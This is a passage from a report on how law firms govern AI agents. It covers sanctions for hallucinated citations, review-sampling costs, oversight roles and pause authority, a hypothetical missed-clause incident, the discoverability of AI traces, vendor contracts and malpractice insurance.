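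### A law firm with an AI policy and five false citations

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama sanctioned three lawyers at Butler Snow. The firm had adopted a written AI policy in June 2023. Under that policy, lawyers needed written permission from the head of their practice group to use a tool like ChatGPT for legal research, and they had to check the results by traditional methods.

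The firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner. One lawyer drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. A partner added citations from ChatGPT without asking permission or checking them. The drafting lawyer did not usually check citations from his supervisors, so he read the additions only for grammar and typing errors. He then filed the motions. The head of the practice group had not reviewed the first motion. He scanned the second and replied within about fifteen minutes, focusing on the facts and headings because the partner had already reviewed it. The prisoner's lawyers found the five false citations.

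The partner's own check failed first, but a check before filing could still have stopped the error. The drafting lawyer could have found the problem by looking up the five citations, even without knowing that the partner had used AI. The policy relied on the person using AI to verify the results, and the firm had no separate step at filing to confirm this. The two supervisors added little protection, because each lawyer assumed that another had checked the authorities.

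Butler Snow then hired another firm, whose 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. Five in 2,400 is about 0.2%, so a random sample of 100 citations would have had only about a 19% chance of including any of the five. A firm that wants to keep false citations out of court therefore has to check every citation, which Butler Snow promised to do before each filing.

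The court publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It did not sanction the firm. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, the judge wrote that the firm had acted reasonably in trying to prevent the misconduct.

A signature does not help if the signer has not read the document. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a partner ignored her firm's rule on verifying AI output, and her local co-counsel had let her add his signature to filings he had not read. The court fined both lawyers and removed them from the case.

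### Does checking cancel the saving?

A lawyer who spends 15 minutes on each contract needs 100 hours to read all 400. Reading the 28 flagged contracts and a random sample of 100 others takes 32 hours. That saves 68 hours, but the sample will more likely than not omit both contracts with a missed clause.

One view is that checking cancels most of the benefit of using AI. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox": the more work a tool does, the more a lawyer has to verify, which often leaves little net gain. If the client needs all 30 clauses and only a full reading can find them, the lawyer still spends 100 hours and also pays for the agent.

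The argument for review in proportion to risk, which the ABA's opinion allows, is that some checks take much less time than redoing the work. When the system quotes a clause and gives the page, a lawyer can confirm it in a minute or two. The experiment on debt cases supports this, since students worked faster with highlighted passages even though they still made every decision themselves. A similar saving of 25.9% would reduce the 100 hours to 74. This estimate is more cautious than 32 hours because it assumes that a lawyer still considers every contract.

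Saving time is harder on the 372 contracts marked clear, because there is no passage to confirm. The table compares four ways of reviewing the acquisition, all at 15 minutes a contract.

| What the lawyer reads | Time | Missed clauses left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 flagged contracts | 7 hours | 2 |
| Those 28 and about 20 that a second search flags | 12 hours | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Those 28 and a random 100 others | 32 hours | 1.5 |
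| All 400 | 100 hours | 0 to 0.5 |

The range for the second search assumes it finds 40% to 80% of what the first search missed. The upper figure for a full reading assumes the lawyer overlooks three out of 11 clauses, the rate at which unaided students overlooked the most serious defects. The other figures assume the lawyer notices every clause in the contracts they read.

At an illustrative $400 an hour, reading all 400 contracts costs $27,200 more than reading the flagged contracts and the sample, and finds about 1.5 more clauses on average, at roughly $18,600 each. The second search adds only five hours of reading, or $2,000, on top of the 28 flagged contracts. It finds 0.8 to 1.6 more clauses, at $1,250 to $2,500 each before the cost of running the search.

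These figures suggest that checking does not have to cancel the saving. After a second search, the lawyer can use some of the remaining time to read the most important contracts in full. Reading the contracts of the 20 largest suppliers takes five hours. That is easy to justify if losing one of these suppliers could cost the buyer millions, but it is harder to justify paying $18,600 to find a clause in a contract for office stationery.

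The paradox barely applies to citations. Even at ten minutes each, checking the five that the partner added in *Johnson v. Dunn* would have taken less than an hour. Butler Snow instead paid for 28 lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations.

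## Who does this work, and with what tools?

Governing a legal agent takes a responsible lawyer, an owner for the agent, a reviewer, an engineer, someone in charge of the firm's risk, and the vendor. In a large firm these are different people, while a sole practitioner fills every role except the vendor's.

### Who decides, and who can stop an agent?

The lawyer on the acquisition can judge what a missed clause means for the buyer but may not know which other teams use the same agent. The engineer can identify those teams but can't advise the buyer. The table below shows one possible way to divide the decisions between them.

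| Role | Decides | Needs to see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible lawyer | Whether work is ready to leave the firm | Sources, unread files, unresolved conflicts | The agent on this matter |
| Agent's owner | What the agent is for and which version lawyers use | Errors from all matters, test results | The agent on every matter |
| Reviewer | Whether a sampled piece of work passes | The work and its sources | The release of that work |
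| Engineer | How to test the agent and set its permissions | Traces, blocked actions, notices of model changes | Any tool or permission, in an emergency |
| Risk lead | Which uses the firm allows | Incidents, client terms, insurance terms | Every agent in the firm |
| Vendor | When to change or withdraw its product | Fault reports from firms | The service for all customers |

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. Any lawyer on a matter should be able to pause the agent's work on that matter without asking permission. Only the agent's owner should be able to restart it, and after a serious incident the risk lead should also have to agree.

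Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don't* (2026), an account of a discussion among general counsel, recommends that every agent have a named human owner, a defined scope of authority, a list of the systems it may access, and a point at which it must stop and ask. For a legal team's agents, the owner should be a lawyer.

Some firms already have people in similar posts, such as Michael Adler, director of AI governance and data protection at the law firm Akerman. He and the firm's chief executive argue in *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) that lawyers now supervise "a system of delegated decisions" instead of single answers. Harvey likewise treats publishing an agent as a governance decision, because other lawyers will rely on its workflow.

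The engineer's work can take more than one person. Latham & Watkins' job description *Legal Knowledge Engineer* (2026) includes checking output quality and developing evaluation datasets. The firm's *Legal Workflow Engineer* (2026) covers building AI workflows for a practice group. With this split, the person who builds an agent need not also write its tests. Both posts report to the same manager, however, so a firm with this structure should also send test results directly to its risk lead.

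Other roles combine governance with promoting the tools. Wilson Sonsini's *AI Systems Manager* is responsible for the administration, adoption and governance of the firm's AI systems, including agents. Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI Governance Program Manager* is expected to set up an operating model for agents, drive adoption and help measure returns. Someone whose success depends on adoption has a reason to hesitate before suspending a popular agent. A more senior executive could make that decision. *Arnold & Porter Names Director Of IT Apps As Chief AI Officer* (Perez, 2026) reports that several firms have recently appointed such an executive to oversee AI.

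### Which tools do they need?

One product may perform several of the functions below, but each has a limit that a person has to cover.

| Function | What the tool does | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | Lists each agent, its owner, its version and its matters | Agents that nobody registered |
| Access control | Limits the folders and tools an agent can use | Whether the agent uses them properly |
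| Trace recording | Saves what the agent read, called, wrote and handed over | Whether a lawyer checked the work |
| Citation checking | Looks up authorities and compares quotations | Which authorities are missing |
| Test suite | Reruns matters with known answers | Performance on new kinds of work |
| Alerts | Report blocked actions and unread files | Errors that break no rule |
| Approval queue | Holds an action until a named person releases it | Whether that person read it |

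The inventory may be the hardest to complete. Participants in the Legal 500 discussion found agents hidden inside vendors' products or built by enthusiastic employees without review. The Law Gazette cites research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only about one organisation in five kept a real-time inventory of its agents. Foley, the law firm in the Legal 500 article, needs an inventory that covers all the products it uses: Harvey, Microsoft Copilot, CoCounsel, Draftwise, Relativity and its own FoleyChat.

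For some functions, a firm can start with public resources. It can look up citations in CourtListener and model its own tests on Harvey's published benchmark tasks. Harvey also advises firms to log traces of an agent's plans, actions, sources and outputs. A buyer should ask any vendor to demonstrate this logging on a test matter and export the log, because a log that only the vendor can open is little use in an incident.

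Certificates do not replace such a demonstration. Those held by Harvey, for example, do not show how many change-of-control clauses its product will miss. The Law Gazette reports that Harvey was the first legal AI company to earn AIUC-1, a certification for the security, safety and reliability of agents. The company behind it, AIUC, also sells insurance for agents. Harvey also holds certificates for information security, privacy and AI management.

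### From a missed clause to a new test

Suppose the buyer has the report on the 400 supplier contracts and plans to sign on Friday. On Tuesday, an associate reads one of the contracts marked clear and finds that its definition of "assignment" includes a sale of the manufacturer's shares. The associate tells the responsible lawyer, who pauses the agent's work on the acquisition and warns the deal team not to rely on the report.

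The owner then has to decide whether to stop the agent elsewhere. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, suggest restricting the permissions of an agent that exceeds its authority, or reconfiguring, suspending or retiring it. This agent stayed within its authority, but the same responses can work when an agent produces poor-quality work. The owner suspends the agent's contract review across the firm and lets it continue to index documents.

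Before anyone changes the agent, the engineer saves its traces, instructions and model version. The traces show that the subagent searched for "change of control" and never opened the definitions. According to the inventory, the agent used the same instructions on five other deals, where it marked 1,100 contracts clear.

Errors like this can easily spread. ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability*, by an executive at the legal services company Lineal, describes a discovery agent that applies a filter wrongly and leaves out relevant documents on several matters before anyone notices. If the agent missed clauses in the 1,100 contracts from the other deals at the same rate as on the acquisition (two in 372), it missed about six. A new search for any clause triggered by a share sale might flag 60 of those contracts, which lawyers could read in 15 hours at 15 minutes each. Without a record of which instructions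 each deal used, the firm would have to recheck every deal the agent had worked on.

On the acquisition, lawyers reread all 372 contracts marked clear and find the second missed clause. The corrected report lists all 30 contracts and marks the two additions, so the buyer's bankers and accountants can see what changed.

The responsible lawyer should call the client as soon as the first error is confirmed, without waiting for the investigation to end. ABA Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material error, such as one reasonably likely to harm the client. Before Friday, the buyer can still ask the supplier for consent, negotiate the price or delay signing. The risk lead should contact the malpractice insurer the same day, because policies often require prompt notice and restrict admissions of liability. If the other deals also have errors, the lawyers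 on those deals should tell their clients without revealing anything about the acquisition.

Finally, the engineer adds both contracts to the test set, with the clients' details removed, along with other contracts in which the same right is hidden in a definition. The corrected agent must pass the whole set, and lawyers review its first few deals in full. The Legal 500 article recommends rehearsing an incident in which an agent is the actor. A firm could rehearse this one to see how long it takes to list the affected matters.

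### Why not keep every trace?

The traces in this incident showed the cause and helped the firm find the other clients at risk. Traces can also help show whether lawyers made reasonable efforts to supervise. For example, a record that a partner approved a 60-page report after nine seconds would help show that they didn't. But traces contain confidential text, and an opponent may ask for them in litigation.

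According to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), American courts generally treat prompts, outputs and conversation logs like other electronic records. A party must keep any relevant records once it has a duty to preserve evidence. A user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it, even if it is on a vendor's server. A firm also can't assume that the vendor will always delete records on schedule. In May 2025, a judge in copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

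### What did courts decide in 2026?

The two most important protections are *attorney-client privilege*, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and *work product*, which covers material prepared for litigation. A party usually loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will obtain it.

National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* compares the first four rulings in the table below. National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* covers *Villanueva*, and Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) covers *Conservation Law Foundation*.

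| Case | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Michigan, February) | ChatGPT material of a plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *United States v. Heppner* (New York, February) | A defendant's chats with Claude | Not protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March) | A plaintiff's AI-assisted preparation | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas, June) | ChatGPT chats of a company's principal | Mostly protected, but the company had to list the discovery material it shared |
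| *Villanueva* (Nevada, September) | An expert's ChatGPT history | Prompts and drafts protected, AI case summaries disclosed |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon* (Connecticut, November) | Prompts that selected documents for an expert | Disclosed |

*Heppner* and *Warner* differ partly in their reasoning. Dechert's *Ask AI, Lose Privilege?* (2026) explains that the defendant in *Heppner* used Claude without his lawyers' direction, under terms that let Anthropic pass his inputs to third parties. According to National Law Review's *AI, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026), the court in *Warner* called AI programs "tools, not persons", so using one was not disclosure to an opponent.

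Lawyers still disagree about *Heppner*. McCormack and Klapper (who founded a company that sells AI to courts) criticize it in the *Sedona Conference Journal*, and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends it. Critics reasonably point out that using Gmail to write to a lawyer does not destroy privilege. But some AI vendors may reuse what customers type, whereas a word processor on the lawyer's own computer does not. A firm can avoid much of the dispute by using a tool whose contract forbids this.

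None of the six rulings concerned a law firm's traces of its own agents. In two earlier cases, *Tremblay* (2024) and *Concord* (2025), courts treated lawyers' prompts as work product, but found that the parties had given up the protection by relying on the prompts and outputs in their court papers. Protection is harder to claim in the acquisition, because the firm did not prepare its report for litigation and would have to rely mainly on attorney-client privilege, for which the vendor's confidentiality terms matter more. If the buyer sues the firm over the missed clauses, the privilege will not help the firm much, because it belongs to the buyer.

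The two rulings on experts are easier to reconcile. The prompts in *Villanueva* revealed how the expert was thinking about the case. In *Conservation Law Foundation*, the expert's team used GPT-4o to choose which documents she would read, so the judge treated the prompts as part of the basis for the expert's opinions. The team had no complete record of those prompts. A firm that lets subagents select documents for an expert should therefore save every instruction the subagents receive.

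### When does an agent's access count as disclosure?

The ruling most directly about agents came in December 2026. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Alan Tillman represented himself against Airbnb. A protective order limited what the parties could do with each other's confidential documents. It required anyone who intended to "submit" those documents to an AI tool to certify in writing beforehand that they could delete them and keep them secure.

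Tillman kept Airbnb's documents on his own drive and let Codex, an OpenAI agent, read the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. The magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the documents, barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, and ordered him to pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion. Tillman also acknowledged that he could not vouch for the documents' deletion from the provider's backups.

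This is one magistrate judge's reading of one clause, and either side could object to it. But it gives law firms a good reason to check protective orders before an engineer connects a matter folder to an agent, because the breach may already have happened by the time a lawyer types a prompt.

Parties to a lawsuit can also agree in advance on how to treat AI records. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes one such order, from *Air-Evac v. Aetna*. The order treats prompts, outputs and logs from permitted tools as work product, except for required expert disclosures. It allows enterprise tools to handle confidential material only if they neither train on it nor retain it. Duane Morris warns that such limits on vendors should not lead a firm to delete records it has a duty to preserve.

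As a practical compromise, the firm can keep the trace in its own matter file, under the same access limits and deletion date as the other documents, and have the vendor delete its copy promptly. If a dispute becomes likely, the risk lead suspends deletion at both the firm and the vendor, unless a court order requires otherwise.

### What should the vendor's contract include?

A firm's contract with an AI vendor should forbid training on client data, limit retention and access by subcontractors, and give the firm a right to deletion. In *Morgan*, the court made a contractual ban on training a condition of putting confidential information into an AI tool (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). A ban on training doesn't stop a vendor from keeping the data, so the firm needs a separate term on retention. The order in *Air-Evac* names Harvey and Legora as examples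 of enterprise tools but makes no finding about any particular subscription, so each firm must check its own settings.

Contracts for agents need further terms. ACEDS reports that some firms negotiate audit rights, help with tracing errors, and documentation of logging and testing before deployment. The incident on the acquisition is a reason to add advance notice of model changes and a fixed period in which the firm can keep using the old version. Without these, the engineer may be unable to rerun the agent that made the mistake.

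Liability is harder to negotiate. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* notes that most AI suppliers significantly limit their liability. Professional indemnity policies commonly exclude situations where a contract limits the insurer's ability to recover money from someone else. A firm that accepts a vendor's low liability cap could therefore weaken its insurance, and should ask its insurer about the clause before signing.

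### What do clients and insurers ask for?

Raconteur advises corporate legal departments to require their law firms to disclose which AI tools they use and for which tasks, keep a record that names the human reviewers, and follow a list of tasks that only people may do. A client might, for example, let an agent draft a memo but not file a motion. The advice comes largely from an executive at Thomson Reuters, who also suggests clients may want to insist on tools like the company's own CoCounsel. He thinks firms should provide prompts only on request, because they may contain valuable know-how. In the acquisition, the client would learn more about quality from a list of unread contracts and the name of the lawyer who checked the report than from the prompts.

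Seven of 13 malpractice insurers surveyed by the broker EPIC reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year, according to Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*. Bolivar, in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*, adds that the 13 cover more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning American law firms. Because the result is a count of insurers, it does not show how common such claims are or whether agents caused any of them. Conflicts of interest remain the leading cause of malpractice claims in the survey, so the barrier between clients matters to an insurer at least as much as the accuracy of a report.

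Many underwriters now ask extra questions about AI. Browne Jacobson suggests asking law firms how they detect errors, whether clients consent to the use of AI, and whether a person reviews all AI-generated legal work before it reaches a court or client. A firm that moves from full review to sampling would have to change its answer to the last question, and should tell its insurer before making the move.

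Professional liability cover for AI use varies. Insurance Insider reports broad AI exclusions in policies from Hamilton and Berkley, while a broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says the vast majority of law firm policies have no express exclusion. Even without one, some insurers narrow cover through definitions, endorsements and the questions on application forms, according to Fenwick. Crosby, a law firm built around AI, is seeking liability insurance for its agents so that they can work without a lawyer reviewing every output. Insurance could compensate a client for a missed clause, but the lawyer would still have a professional duty to supervise.

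### What can a sole practitioner do?

A lawyer working alone cannot build path policies or run 20 subagents through a test suite, but can limit what an agent is able to do. A sole practitioner could easily copy Tillman's set-up, a desktop agent with access to a folder of case files. In a safer version, the lawyer first checks any protective order, then gives the agent a separate folder with copies of only the documents it needs for one task. The agent has no access to email or court filing, so the lawyer sends everything personally.

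The inventory can be a single page listing each agent, what it may open, when it was last tested and how to disconnect it. The lawyer should try disconnecting each agent once on a dummy matter. They should also read the vendor's terms on training, retention and disclosure, because an "enterprise" subscription doesn't guarantee particular terms on any of these. After each task, the lawyer can save to the matter file the instruction, the output and a short note of what they checked.

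A small test is worth running, but it is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that makes no serious errors on ten closed contracts could still make them in as many as 26% of contracts, at 95% confidence. A sole practitioner should therefore keep reading every important document in full and use the agent mainly to catch what they missed. For a deal with 400 contracts, that may take more hours than one person has, and the lawyer would need to bring in help or decline the work.
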